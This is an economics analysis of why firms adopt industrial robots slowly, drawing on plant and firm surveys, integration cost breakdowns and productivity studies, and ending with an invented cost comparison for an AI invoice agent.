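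In Humlum's model, part of the profit a firm gains from adopting robots comes from taking sales away from its competitors, so waiting costs a firm more than the savings it forgoes. This pressure to adopt can weaken for firms that have already fallen behind, because their lost sales leave them less output over which to spread the cost of adoption, and a robot may no longer pay for itself.

Experience is another reason to start early. In *Anatomy of Automation*, Baksy, Chandler and Lambert (2025) tracked UK manufacturing plants' use of computer-controlled machine tools, which cut and drill parts, from 2005 to 2023. Plants that bought their first such machine increased employment by about 6% over the next four years, compared with plants in the same industry that didn't. Employment grew by more at plants that added to the machines they already had, and the share of manufacturing workers in their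 workforce fell, which suggests that they reorganised production more deeply.

That is what one would expect if plants learn by using the machines. But the plants that bought more machines may have been better suited to them from the start, and employment growth is not the same as profit. The survey records only whether a plant uses robots, so Baksy and colleagues could not make the same comparison for them. Humlum's data show that Danish firms took several years to adjust after adopting robots. A firm that starts two years late may therefore still be adjusting when its competitors have finished.

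If experience with agents builds up in the same way, a firm can justify a first project that loses money. A loss of $5,000 is worth bearing if the lessons cut $5,000 from the set-up cost of each of the next two projects. The project is a bad investment if the next model makes those lessons useless, or if a competitor can wait and then get them for free by hiring the engineer who learned them.

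## Which plants adopt robots, and how fast do robots spread?

High hurdle rates, busy engineers and the option to wait give firms reasons to delay buying a robot that would pay for itself. For a long time it was hard to tell which firms did this, because most data counted robots by country and industry, not by plant. Statistical agencies have since begun surveying plants and firms directly. The surveys show fairly clearly which of them own robots, but provide much weaker evidence about why.

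### Few plants, many workers

In 2022, about 6.4% of US manufacturing plants had robots. Those plants employed about a quarter of all manufacturing workers, so the average plant with robots had about five times as many workers as the average plant without them. Only 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer had robots, compared with 41% of plants with a thousand or more. These figures come from the 2022 Economic Census, as reported in The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter post on robotics policy.

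The census asked plants how many industrial robots they were running, how many they had bought that year and how much they had spent. According to the Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025), a plant counted as having robots if it reported any robots or any spending on them. The response rate was 60%, and the bureau labels the results experimental. The Body Problem describes the census as a walk of the factory floor, but it was a questionnaire, so the newsletter's figures are best treated as approximate. They do fit some older figures. The newsletter puts two in five of Michigan's manufacturing workers at plants with robots, and ITIF's *The Midwest and Great Plains Are Regional Leaders in Industrial Robot Usage* (2022), a think tank's note on official data, gives 39.5% for 2019.

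*The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) reports that 9.8% of plants had robots in 2018 and 11.1% in 2019, which are higher shares than in 2022. Robots probably didn't become rarer, because the earlier figures come from an annual survey sent only to the larger plants, roughly a third of the total, and leaving out small plants raises the share with robots. It has much less effect on the share of workers at plants with robots, because small plants employ few people. That share was 25.7% in 2019, about the same as in 2022.

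The 2023 Annual Business Survey asked firms in nearly all industries which technologies they used to produce their goods or services. The Body Problem reports that 32% used specialised software, 13% specialised equipment and 1.3% robots. Among manufacturers, the figures were 31%, 30% and 8.3%. The survey went to 850,000 of the country's 4.9 million employers and had a 62% response rate, according to NCSES, the federal statistics centre that sponsors it with the Census Bureau. An NCSES table from an earlier round, *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, puts robot use at 1.8% for 2016 to 2018. That round had no "not applicable" option, so the lower figure in 2023 isn't good evidence of a decline.

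Germany is the largest robot market in Europe, but robots are rare there too. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2020) reports that 1.55% of all plants used robots in 2018. The data cover about 15,000 plants and come from questions the researchers added to the 2019 round of a long-running survey. Even in plastics and motor vehicles, two of the industries that use robots most, around three quarters of plants had none. *Robotics Technologies Adoption* (Chatti, Di Marco and Li, 2024) reports from an official survey that 2.0% of Canadian enterprises had adopted robots by 2022.

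| Manufacturers in | What the record counts | Year | Share with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Economic Census) | Plants | 2022 | 6.4% |
| US (Annual Business Survey) | Firms | 2022 | 8.3% |
| Germany | Plants | 2018 | 8.2% |
| Canada | Enterprises with ten or more employees | 2022 | 8.4% |
| Denmark | Firms | 2018 | 31% |

The table is a poor guide to which country is ahead because the sources measure adoption differently. A firm with ten plants and one robot counts as an adopter in a survey of firms, but nine of its plants count as non-adopters in a survey of plants. The Canadian definition centres on robots with image recognition or other AI, which leaves out many ordinary welding arms. Denmark's much higher share comes from Humlum, who combined customs records of imported robots with a survey by the national statistics office. That difference in method may account for some of the gap.

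### Why do big plants go first?

Large plants are more likely to have robots in every country with detailed records. German plants with robots employ about four times as many people as other plants in the same industry and state. In Canada, 9.1% of enterprises with more than 250 employees had adopted robots, compared with 1.6% of those with 10 to 99. According to Deng and colleagues, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka also found more adoption among Spanish manufacturers that were larger, exported or had many low-skilled workers.

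This pattern has several possible explanations. The usual one is that installing a robot costs about the same whether it will weld a thousand parts or a million, so only a plant with high output recovers the cost.

Robots seem to help firms grow, but not by enough to explain why plants with robots are four or five times as large as the rest. Humlum found that sales rose by a fifth after firms adopted robots, and Koch and his co-authors found that output rose by 20% to 25% in Spain. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, found that employment at US plants that adopted robots rose by about 15% relative to similar plants that didn't. Deng and colleagues also found that plants were already larger before they adopted robots. Among German plants without robots in 2014, one with about five times the employment of another was 1.6 percentage points more likely to adopt them over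 the next four years, when the average chance was only 2.5%.

Firms may also buy robots because they are already growing and need the capacity. Humlum tried to account for this by pairing each of 454 adopters with a firm in the same industry whose sales and share of pay going to production workers had followed a similar path over the previous three years. The pairs also had similar employment and wages. This is a reasonable way to estimate how robots affect a firm, but if an adopter had just won a large contract that didn't yet show in its sales, growth caused by the contract would be attributed to the robot. The comparison also provides little evidence about why the firm bought the robot.

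Large plants may be more likely to have a robot simply because they have more places to put one. If every production line had a 1.6% chance of having a robot, a plant with 33 lines would have a 41% chance of having at least one, even if robots had no fixed cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this concern and checked it by looking at robots per worker. If the number of places were the only reason, that ratio would be about the same at small and large plants, but they found that it rises with plant size. *Robot Hubs*, a short draft by Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, suggests that a plant may need a minimum scale before robots make sense.

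Their data on about 35,000 plants also help separate the effect of a plant's size from the effect of its access to money. A small plant owned by a large company can draw on the company's cash and engineers. If small plants went without robots mainly because they lacked those resources, having a large parent should make robots more likely. But among plants of the same size, those with a larger parent firm were no more likely to have robots, and in some comparisons were less likely. This suggests that the volume of work at the site matters more than the owner's resources, although a large company may also choose to spend its money on its larger plants.

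ITIF's *A Time to Act* (2025) quotes a claim that smaller companies earn back the cost of robots faster, in 1.2 to two years for those with 150 to 200 employees and two to five years for those with 200 to 500. Scale could still be decisive, because the claim covers only companies that bought robots, and smaller companies may buy them only when the case is overwhelming.

A plant's size is a poor guide to whether it will adopt robots. Humlum calculates that if all Danish firms had faced the same cost of adoption, those with robots would have been about six times as large as the rest in 2018. If size had played no part in the decision, they would have been only 20% larger, because robots help firms grow. They were actually 2.6 times as large, so many firms of similar size must have made different choices. In Goldschlag, Jones and colleagues' *Imputing Establishment Robotics Data* (2022), a Census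 Bureau technical note, models that used a plant's state, industry, size and age were bad at predicting whether it had robots, but gave sound totals for whole states and industries.

Productivity is also a weak predictor of adoption, although economic models usually assume that the most productive firms automate first. Deng and colleagues found no link between productivity and adoption among German plants once they accounted for size. When they measured size by sales instead of employment, more productive plants were less likely to adopt robots. They suggest that some less productive plants buy robots to catch up, but other explanations are possible, and they consider their sales figures less reliable than their employment figures.

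### Too expensive, or no use for one?

Most firms without robots say they have no use for them. In the 2023 US survey, 71% of all firms and 55% of manufacturers said robots were "not applicable to this business". In Canada, 94.7% of enterprises called robots not relevant, and only 1.0% said robots applied to their business but they had no plans to adopt them. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that cost explains fairly little of why firms don't adopt robots, since a firm with no use for a robot wouldn't buy one at any price.

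The Body Problem tries to avoid this problem by looking only at firms that consider a technology applicable. Among firms that see a use for robots, about 19% of those with one to four employees have them, compared with 79% of those with 25,000 or more. For specialised software, the figures are 78% and 92%. The newsletter concludes that small firms want robots but can't absorb the cost of integrating them.

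The largest firms use robots at 27 times the rate of the smallest, and more of that gap arises before a firm gets as far as an investment proposal than after. The largest firms are 6.7 times as likely to consider robots applicable, and among firms that do, the largest are four times as likely to have them. These ratios are imprecise because only 362 firms fall into the largest size group and some of the estimates have very wide margins of error.

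"Not applicable" can mean two things. A machine shop that makes a hundred different parts a month, a few of each, may give that answer because no robot can handle the parts, or because programming a robot for every part would cost more than the work is worth. A lower price would persuade the shop to adopt robots in the second case, but in the first it would need a better robot. No published survey separates these two reasons.

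Firms also make mistakes on surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared single-plant manufacturers' answers about robots in two Census Bureau surveys and found that a significant share of the manufacturers gave answers that seemed inconsistent. The surveys defined robots differently and covered different periods, which may explain some of the inconsistency. But because so few firms have robots, even a few wrong answers can change the results considerably.

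About 25% of Canadian adopters said difficulty recruiting qualified staff was a significant obstacle, 21% cited a low return or long payback period, and just under 20% cited integrating the technology with existing systems. All of these firms went ahead, so their answers don't show what stopped firms that didn't adopt. The answers are consistent with the finding from finance chiefs that skilled people can be as scarce as money.

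The software figures may be a better guide than the robot figures for agents that need little custom work. Specialised software also has to fit a firm's data and procedures, but most small firms that see a use for it already have it.

### Most adopters buy once

In Danish data from 1995 to 2015, 70.4% of the firms that bought robots did so in only one year. On average, 90.5% of a firm's spending on robots fell in its peak year. The average firm spent about $600,000 on the machines alone.

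Firms normally seem to adopt robots through a single large purchase, though the data may exaggerate this pattern somewhat. A firm that first bought robots in 2014 had only a year left in the data to buy more, and customs records can miss a robot that a dealer imports and resells.

However, the typical robot works at a plant that has dozens, even though the typical adopter makes a single decision about one or two. The median German manufacturing plant with robots had two of them in 2018, while the top tenth had 40 on average. Across all industries, the top 5% of robot-using plants owned 52% of the robots. Plants that already used robots also bought many of the new ones, and a significant share of the purchases in 2018 replaced old machines.

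A firm that has never owned a robot must usually get one large proposal approved, based on a forecast it has no experience to check, whereas a car maker adding its 141st robot knows what the previous 140 cost and saved. High hurdle rates and strict payback rules may therefore do more to stop firms from buying their first robots than to limit purchases by firms that already have them.

### Robots cluster, and nobody is sure why

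US robots are concentrated in a few places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tenth of metropolitan and smaller urban areas with the most robots had over 77% of the total in 2018, while half of the areas had almost none. Much of this reflects where factories are, but large differences remain within a single industry. Among plants that make cars and other transport equipment, an average of less than 1% had robots in the quarter of states with the lowest rates, compared with 39% in the quarter with the highest.

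To account for differences in industry mix, they compared robot use at each area's plants with the national rate for the same industries. They called areas in the top quarter with at least 20 plants in the data "robot hubs". Across 250 areas, those with at least one robot integrator, a firm that installs robots for manufacturers, were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be hubs. Hubs also had more union members and a higher share of production workers. Areas that had been major manufacturing centres 30 years earlier were not clearly more or less likely to be hubs.

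A plant was also more likely to have robots if other plants in the same area and industry did. The published version, *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2025), calls this "suggestive of agglomeration and peer effects". A plant manager who can visit a working robot across town will have a better idea of what it saves. But neighbouring plants may also have robots because they supply the same car maker, which demands the same precision. Nearby integrators may make robots cheaper to install, or they may have opened offices there because the plants already had robots.

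The data behind these findings all come from one year, so they can't show whether the integrator or the robots came first. Clustering could therefore mean that lack of information slows adoption, if managers learn from their neighbours, or that price does, if a local integrator saves a plant the cost of bringing engineers from another state.

### Do higher wages lead firms to buy robots?

Saving labour is one motive for adopting robots. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, 50.8% of US businesses with robots said they used them to automate tasks that people had done. A similar share, allowing for sampling error, wanted better products or more reliable processes. Only 9.5% said that robots had increased the size of their workforce, and 8.1% said that robots had reduced it.

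Higher wages should make robots more attractive, since each hour of labor saved is worth more. Suppose a pay rise increases the hypothetical robot cell's savings from $90,000 to $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 15%, its net present value rises from $104,000 to $149,000. But the payback period falls only from three years and four months to three years, so a firm that requires payback within two years would still reject it.

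The best evidence on wages in these records comes from Germany, which introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour on 1 January 2015. Deng and colleagues found that manufacturing plants that had to raise pay to comply were more likely to adopt robots by 2018 than other plants in the same industry and state. They found no such effect outside manufacturing, and no statistically significant effect across all plants combined. They also cite a study of Chinese firms by Fan, Hu and Tang that found a similar result.

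This result is consistent with wages driving adoption, and it is better evidence than a comparison of high-wage and low-wage regions would be, but it isn't proof, because the plants that had to raise pay weren't chosen at random. They were plants with low-paid workers, which may do more of the simple, repetitive work that robots are good at. Deng and colleagues account for the share of low-skilled workers, but two plants with the same share can still do very different work.

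In the US data, plants with robots pay less per worker than other plants, and in Germany, manufacturers with robots employ more low-skilled workers than others of their size. The number of people who do the same simple job may matter more in the decision to adopt robots than what each of them earns, because a robot that replaces three people on $20 an hour saves more than one that replaces a single person on $50.

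The link between unions and robot hubs is harder to interpret. Employers in unionised areas may want robots because labour costs more or is harder to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that unions might also help by working with employers on training. They can't distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

Researchers studying Spain and France have concentrated on what happens to firms after they adopt robots. Deng and colleagues list a Spanish study by Koch and his co-authors and two French studies among those that find productivity gains. One of the French studies, by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, combined customs data with three other sources to identify the firms that actually used the robots. These productivity gains make the low rates of adoption more puzzling. Part of the explanation is probably that the firms that buy robots are the ones that expect large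 gains, so adopters' gains overstate what other firms are missing.

### How fast have robots spread?

Robot adoption in Danish manufacturing took from around 1990 to 2018 to reach 31%, an average of 1.1 percentage points a year. Adoption was speeding up by the end of that period, and adopters already accounted for half of manufacturing sales when Humlum wrote in 2021.

In Germany, the share of manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.2% in 2014 to 8.2% in 2018. The 2014 figure is an estimate, because Deng and colleagues didn't ask about earlier years until 2019, and about 17% of the robot-using plants in the sample didn't report how many robots they had in 2014. Even on the most cautious assumption about those plants, the share rose by more than a third. Outside manufacturing, the share nearly doubled, from 0.5% to 0.9%.

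Four years of data are a weak basis for a forecast. Half of German manufacturing plants would have robots about 55 years after 2018 if the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or after about 16 years if it kept growing by the same percentage. New technologies have often spread along an S-curve, which gives some support to the faster path for a while. But many of the plants without robots may have no use for one, in which case growth would slow well before the share reached half.

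US figures show little change in robot adoption or spending. Plants with robots employed 22.5% of manufacturing workers in 2018, 25.7% in 2019 and about a quarter in 2022, though the 2022 figure comes from a different survey. The Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment* reports spending of $13.0 billion across all industries in 2022, not significantly more than the $11.5 billion in 2021. Robots made up 1.1% of all equipment spending in both years. The pandemic disrupted investment in this period, so it may not be typical.

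Robot sales have grown much faster than this would suggest. Annual shipments worldwide had risen from about 100,000 in 2010 to almost 400,000, according to International Federation of Robotics figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited in 2023. Sales can grow quickly while the share of plants with robots barely changes, because existing users buy so many of them. The German data show growth from both new and existing users. In electrical equipment, plants that were new to robots added 2.6 times as many robots as the whole industry had owned in 2014. In motor vehicles, where robots were already common, new users contributed far less to growth.

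Robots therefore seem much less widespread when measured by the share of firms or plants that have them than by those businesses' share of employment or revenue. In Canada, the 2.0% of enterprises with robots accounted for 7.5% of employment and 11.5% of revenue. The Body Problem reports that 15% of US transport equipment plants had robots in 2022, but those plants employed 49% of the industry's workers.

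## What does a robot cost beyond the machine itself?

In 2014 a spot-welding robot for a US car plant cost about $33,000, which many small manufacturers could have afforded. Getting it to weld cars cost another $100,000. Official surveys rarely separate these two costs. The Census Bureau, for example, doesn't ask plants how much of their spending on robotic equipment goes to the machine and how much to installation.

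### The bill for one welding robot

The best-known breakdown of robot costs comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Fornino and Manera reproduce its figures for a typical spot-welding robot in the US car industry.

| Cost | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | Change, 2005 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, including its software | $55,000 | $43,000 | $33,000 | −40% |
| Peripherals, such as safety barriers and sensors | $33,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | +36% |
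| Engineering, such as programming and installation | $81,000 | $62,000 | $46,000 | −43% |
| Project management | $13,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 | −31% |
| Total | $182,000 | $156,000 | $133,000 | −27% |

The robot made up 30% of the total cost in 2005 and 25% in 2014. Its price fell by $22,000 over the period, but engineering costs fell more, by $35,000. Peripherals became more expensive, and by 2014 they cost more than the robot. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real decline in the total was larger.

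In 2015, BCG also projected that the total would fall to $117,000 by 2020 and $104,000 by 2025, with the robot still accounting for about a quarter of it. There seems to be no newer public breakdown detailed enough to check these forecasts against.

Car plants are also a favourable case, because they have long experience with robots and weld the same parts in huge numbers. Geary Soska, an engineer with 36 years in applied robotics, gives higher figures in a trade journal article, *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* (2010). Soska writes that an $80,000 robot might need another $200,000 to put it into production, and that a $100,000 robot ended up costing one maker of military aircraft $400,000. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) puts integration at four to five times the cost of the hardware in some projects. These are rules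 of thumb and single cases, so they give a range rather than an average, with the machine making up between a sixth and a third of the total cost.

Soska's budget form for a robot project has nine worksheets. It includes items that a newcomer could easily miss, such as foundations, moving existing equipment, spare parts for the start-up, and separate training for operators, programmers and maintenance staff. Some suppliers quote a low price for the arm and list the controller, or even the wrist, as an optional extra. Soska warns that a manager who leaves something out has little chance of getting more money once senior management has approved the budget.

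### Why installation takes months

After an engineer writes the first version of the robot's program, a team usually assembles and tests the robot cell away from the factory, according to *BANSAI* (2024), a paper on robot programming. Many large companies, such as car makers, then check the program against their own internal standards. The cell joins the production line only after that, and staff gradually raise its speed until it is fast and reliable enough.

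The factory can change before the robot is installed. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* includes an integrator's account of a system that needed design changes because, by the time of installation, a pole stood in the robot's path.

Such surprises make integration hard to budget for. *Knowledge-based cost engineering for industrial robot systems* (2015), a conference paper from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, criticises established costing methods for being unable to model integration work or make good use of lessons from earlier projects. Standards would help, but *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on AI for robots, reports that common standards and guidelines for integration are still lacking.

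### What integrators do, and what they charge for

Most robot makers don't have the staff to adapt their machines to every customer, so integrators do it. They work out which tasks a robot could take over, then design, program and install the robot cell.

Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, model a firm's choice between using an integrator and adopting robots directly. Using an integrator has a lower fixed cost (f_b) than adopting directly (f_d), because the firm needs fewer specialists of its own. But the integrator's charges multiply the price of the firm's capital by a factor λ > 1, so the extra cost grows with the amount of capital the firm uses. A firm should therefore adopt directly only if it is large enough for the savings on capital to exceed f_d − f_b.

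As a simplified example, suppose an in-house robotics team costs $300,000 to set up and an integrator's margin adds $50,000 to each cell. The in-house team saves money only if the firm builds more than six cells. A firm that wants one or two would spend less by hiring the integrator.

The Hungarian data fit this prediction. Békés and colleagues used customs and tax records to identify 352 integrators and their customers between 2015 and 2021. Of the 3,762 adopters that stayed in business throughout, 95% bought through an integrator and 177 imported robots themselves. The direct importers had about twice as many employees as the integrators' customers in the same industry. They were also more productive, but that difference mostly disappeared among firms of similar initial size.

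The 95% may be somewhat too high. Békés and colleagues counted any firm that spent more than €15,000 in a year with an integrator as a robot buyer. Some integrators also do other business, so the count could include a firm that bought only a conveyor. λ is also an assumption of the model. The data show which firms use integrators but don't measure how much the integrators add to running costs.

Interviews with manufacturers give some support to the idea that the costs continue. In *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), companies describe calling the integrator back whenever they make a small change to the line or part of the cell breaks. They also complain of a shortage of integrators, and one company had brought the work in-house because it saw depending on them as a liability. Only 36% of the Hungarian adopters bought just once in seven years. The others may have bought more robots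 or paid for work on the ones they had, but the records don't distinguish between the two.

Between 2015 and 2021, the number of Hungarian integrators grew from 234 to 309, while their annual customers grew from 1,766 to 3,216. The average integrator therefore went from about eight customers a year to ten. If skilled integrators are scarce, cheaper robots may just lengthen the wait for installation.

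### A cost inferred from what firms did

Humlum inferred the cost of adopting robots from firms' decisions rather than from spending records. He calculated how large the sunk cost must have been to explain why so many Danish manufacturers held back from robots, given how much robots helped the firms that bought them. For the average adopter, he estimated this cost at 117% of a year's sales in 1990 and 10% in 2018.

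Humlum's estimate of the cost of adopting robots in 2015 is 25% of a firm's sales, or roughly $3.5 million. Firms seem to have actually spent about half that. Danish adopters paid an average of $600,000 for the machines, and if machines are a third of the total, the whole system cost about $1.8 million, or 13% of sales. Humlum's estimate is higher partly because it also covers the trouble of reorganising production. He concludes that costs other than machinery have slowed the spread of robots.

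Some of the difference could instead come from firms' high hurdle rates. Humlum's model assumes that firms discount future profits at about 4% a year, whereas the finance chiefs in Graham's survey required an average of 15%. An extra $100,000 of profit a year forever is worth about $2.4 million at the model's rate, but only $670,000 at 15%. If a firm rejects a robot because its hurdle rate is 15%, the rejection appears in the model as a very large adoption cost. The estimate is therefore best read as the combined size of everything that held firms back.

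The fall from 117% to 10% also overstates how much easier adoption became for an ordinary firm. In the model, costs vary between firms, and the firms that adopt have unusually low costs. The part of the cost that all firms share still equaled about a year of an adopter's sales in 2018, and it had fallen more slowly than the price of robot hardware.

### Fewer welders, more technicians

Robots also change whom a firm employs. Four years after adopting robots, Danish firms were spending about 20% less on production workers, such as welders and assemblers, than similar firms without robots, and about 30% more on engineers, researchers and skilled technicians. Their total wage bill was 8% higher.

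The extra technical staff don't explain the rise in the total wage bill. Before adoption, line workers received about 40% of the average adopter's wage bill and technical staff 16%. In a firm with a wage bill of $1 million, a 20% cut for line workers saves about $80,000, while a 30% increase for technical staff costs $48,000. For the total to rise by $80,000, the firm must have spent much more on other employees, such as managers and salespeople, which makes sense if its sales had grown by a fifth. Relative to sales, the wage bill fell by about 10%.

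For someone preparing a robot proposal, the more useful comparison is between the $80,000 saved on production pay and the $48,000 spent on technical staff, about 60 cents of every dollar saved. Some of those staff may have been designing products rather than looking after robots, so the robots probably account for less than the full $48,000. But a proposal that counts the welders' wages as savings and leaves out the technicians' wages will make the robot look much more profitable than it is.

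The technicians also have to be available. Ryan Kelly, who promotes new technology to manufacturers at a US trade association, said in Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* that software was making robots easier to program and repurpose, but that there were "not nearly enough people to do that work". At a 2022 conference covered by MIT Sloan, the MIT researcher Ben Armstrong said US manufacturing had too little automation, and he blamed workforce problems, high integration costs and limits in robots' design.

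### Maintenance and product changes

There is little good public data on what it costs to maintain a robot. Stuhlenmiller, Weyand and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Cycle Time and Payload of an Industrial Robot*, simulated a small arm that moves objects from one box to another. The purchase price was the largest part of its lifetime cost. Up to a point, working faster with heavier loads made each item cheaper to move, but two of the arm's joints became much more likely to need replacing.

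They also cite two earlier estimates of a robot's running costs. In one, maintenance makes up 25% and energy 60%, while in the other, spare parts make up 16.3% and energy 9.8%. The energy shares are so far apart that the estimates must cover different costs or very different robots, so neither is safe to use for budgeting.

The simulation also leaves out operators' wages and assumes that repairs take no time. In a factory, a broken joint may stop the whole line, and the lost output can cost more than the joint. *Life Cycle Cost Estimation of Robot Systems* (Zwicker, Hammerstingl and colleagues, 2016) lists planned and unplanned downtime among the things a firm should estimate before buying.

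Robots can be reprogrammed, which should make them cheap to adapt when the product changes. Zwicker and colleagues say changing a robot system costs much less than the initial investment. But manufacturers in *The State of Industrial Robotics* described "re-integration" costs after even small changes to a line, and one said it is often cheaper to throw away all the robots from a dismantled line than to use them elsewhere.

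Both can be right, because the cost of a change depends on how much of the cell stays the same. If the welding robot from 2014 kept its arm and peripherals but all the engineering and project management had to be redone, the change would cost $55,000, or 41% of the original cost. Fitting a new gripper and editing a few lines of the program would cost far less.

Frequent small changes add up, though. If each one repeats a tenth of the original engineering, a plant that changes its product four times a year will spend $18,400 a year on them. After two and a half years, it will have paid for the engineering again. This helps explain why a machine shop with small batches may say that robots don't apply to its business, even if an arm could physically handle its parts.

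### How long do the gains take to arrive?

Even a robot that works well may not make the firm more productive straight away. In *Robot Adoption, Organizational Capital, and the Productivity Paradox*, Rodrigo (2023) found that areas of Brazil that imported more robots showed no clear gain in productivity until five years later, and that the gain peaked after six years.

Rodrigo thinks the delay occurs because firms have to work out again who should do what. Using employment records that follow workers from job to job, he found that the share of workers who changed occupation within the same firm in a given year rose from about 12% to 15% after robots arrived, and took about five years to return to normal. Many of the moves were from production into support work, and the average time employees had spent in their current occupation fell and then slowly recovered. He also checked whether firms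 were hiring and dismissing more people, or recruiting experienced staff from one another, and found no sign of either.

The timing fits, but the productivity figures are for 557 local areas, not individual firms. More than two thirds of Brazil's robots went to the car industry, and robot imports jumped when car makers opened or expanded factories. A new factory takes years to reach full output and attract suppliers, with or without robots. An increase in robot imports of only $3 per worker went with a 2.66% rise in productivity over ten years, far more than $3 of machinery could achieve alone. Robot imports are probably a marker for much larger investments made at the same time.

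In Denmark, productivity took about three years to peak, according to Rodrigo's reading of an earlier version of Humlum's research. Rodrigo suggests that Brazilian firms are slower because dismissing workers is expensive there, so they have to retrain and move existing workers. Three years is therefore a better guide than five for a country where firms can hire and dismiss easily.

Even a shorter delay can substantially reduce the value of an investment. If the hypothetical robot cell saves only $30,000 in its first year and $60,000 in its second, instead of $90,000 in each, its net present value at a 15% discount rate falls from $104,000 to $29,000. The payback period lengthens by a year, and the internal rate of return drops from about 25% to about 17.5%. The cell still passes at the average hurdle rate, but another setback could make its net present value negative.

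### Firms that gave up their robots

Some firms adopt robots and later give them up. Camilo, Gökalp and colleagues studied these firms in *Industrial Robots and Where to Find Them*, a master's project at the Barcelona School of Economics that used an annual survey of more than 2,000 Spanish manufacturers. Firms that gave up robots tended to be smaller than those that kept them, and over half gave them up within four years of adopting them.

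The students suggest that firms learn the true cost of running a robot only after installing it. Their model, in which firms can abandon the robot once they discover that cost, reproduces the pattern in the survey. The explanation is plausible because first-time buyers can overlook many costs.

Reporting errors are another possible explanation. Some US manufacturers gave inconsistent answers when two surveys asked them about robots, and Spanish firms may do the same. A firm that wrongly reports a robot in one survey and corrects itself later will look like one that quickly abandoned it. The finding covers only firms that gave up their robots, so it doesn't mean that half of all adopters fail.

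A customer who rents a robot has little sunk cost and can stop using it more easily than one who bought it. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* described a series of cancelled contracts for security robots, which patrol with video cameras. Some suppliers were rethinking the business, and one of their new ideas was to offer human guards.

### Which costs return with every new site?

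A firm that has installed one robot can avoid some of these costs when it installs another. How many it avoids depends on whether the new robot does the same job in the same plant.

| Cost | When the firm pays it | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Once per robot | Down 40% in US car plants, 2005 to 2014 |
| Fencing, sensors and other peripherals | Once per cell | Up 36% over the same period |
| Engineering and project management | Once per cell, and partly again when the product changes | Down 41% over the same period |
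| Preparing the site, training the first staff, reorganising work | Mostly once per site | No reliable figures |
| Maintenance, spare parts, energy and technicians' pay | Every year | No reliable figures |

A second, identical cell in the same plant can reuse the program, the training and the technicians, so it should cost noticeably less than the first. A cell in another plant needs its own site preparation, trained staff and, if the layout or product differs, much of its own engineering. A company with 20 small plants therefore pays many of the fixed costs 20 times, while a company with one large plant pays them once. This may partly explain why having a large parent company did not make small US plants more likely to own robots.

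Cheaper arms would now lower the cost of a whole system only a little. If the price of the 2014 welding robot had fallen by another 40%, the system would have cost 10% less. The same cut in engineering and project management costs would have saved 17% and made later product changes cheaper. An AI agent needs no arm or fence, but somebody still has to do the engineering and reorganise the work around it.

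## What does an AI agent cost a firm, and when is the money due?

A firm pays most of the cost of a robot before the robot produces anything. Suppliers of AI agents usually charge by use, so the firm pays more of the cost while the agent works. Paying employees to check the agent's work can cost more than the software.

### An invented invoice agent

Suppose suppliers send a manufacturer 20,000 queries a year about unpaid invoices. A clerk takes ten minutes to answer each one, so at $30 an hour the work costs $100,000 a year. The firm is considering an agent that would look up each invoice, work out what went wrong, and draft a reply or schedule a payment.

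Setting up the agent costs $60,000, more than the invented $40,000 project. Of that, the firm spends $20,000 connecting the agent to the accounting system and the mailbox, and $15,000 cleaning the supplier records, which contain duplicates and missing order numbers. Another $10,000 goes to security and access permissions, including a limit on the payments the agent may schedule. The last $15,000 pays for testing the agent on old queries with known answers.

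Once the agent is running, usage fees are $1 a query, or $20,000 a year. A clerk spends four minutes checking each draft, which costs another $40,000 a year. That leaves a saving of $40,000 a year. If the agent lasts three years, the savings are worth about $91,000 at a discount rate of 15%, so the net present value is about $31,000. The project repays its set-up cost in 18 months and would pass a two-year payback rule.

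The forecast of four minutes is a guess, and the project depends on it.

| Review time per query | Saving per year | Net present value at 9% | At 15% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | $40,000 | $41,000 | $31,000 | $18,000 |
| 5 minutes | $30,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | −$1,000 |
| 6 minutes | $20,000 | −$9,000 | −$14,000 | −$21,000 |

If review takes six minutes, the saving halves and the project loses about $14,000 at a 15% discount rate. Three years of savings would only equal the $60,000 set-up cost, so the project would lose money at any discount rate above zero. At 15%, it breaks even if each check takes about 80 seconds longer than planned. Raising the discount rate from 9% to 15% lowers the project's value by $10,000, while one more minute of review per query lowers it by $23,000. Doubling the usage fee would lower it by as much as two more minutes of review.

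Over three years the firm plans to spend $60,000 on set-up, $60,000 on fees and $120,000 on review. Only the set-up cost, a quarter of the total, is due before the agent answers its first real query. The firm can avoid much of the rest by switching the agent off, but its clerks would then have to spend time answering the queries.

### Robot and agent costs side by side

In the table, "avoidable" means that the firm can't get back what it has already paid but can stop paying.

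| Cost | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The machine or model | Arm: up-front, partly recoverable by resale | Usage fees: recurring, avoidable |
| Connection to existing systems | Engineering and installation: up-front, sunk | Links to the firm's software: up-front, sunk |
| Preparation | Foundations and moving equipment: up-front, sunk | Data cleaning: up-front with some upkeep, sunk but often reusable |
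| Limits on what it can do | Fences and sensors: up-front, partly recoverable | Access permissions: up-front with regular updates, sunk |
| Testing | Trials before and after installation: up-front, sunk | Trials on past cases: up-front and after each model change, sunk |
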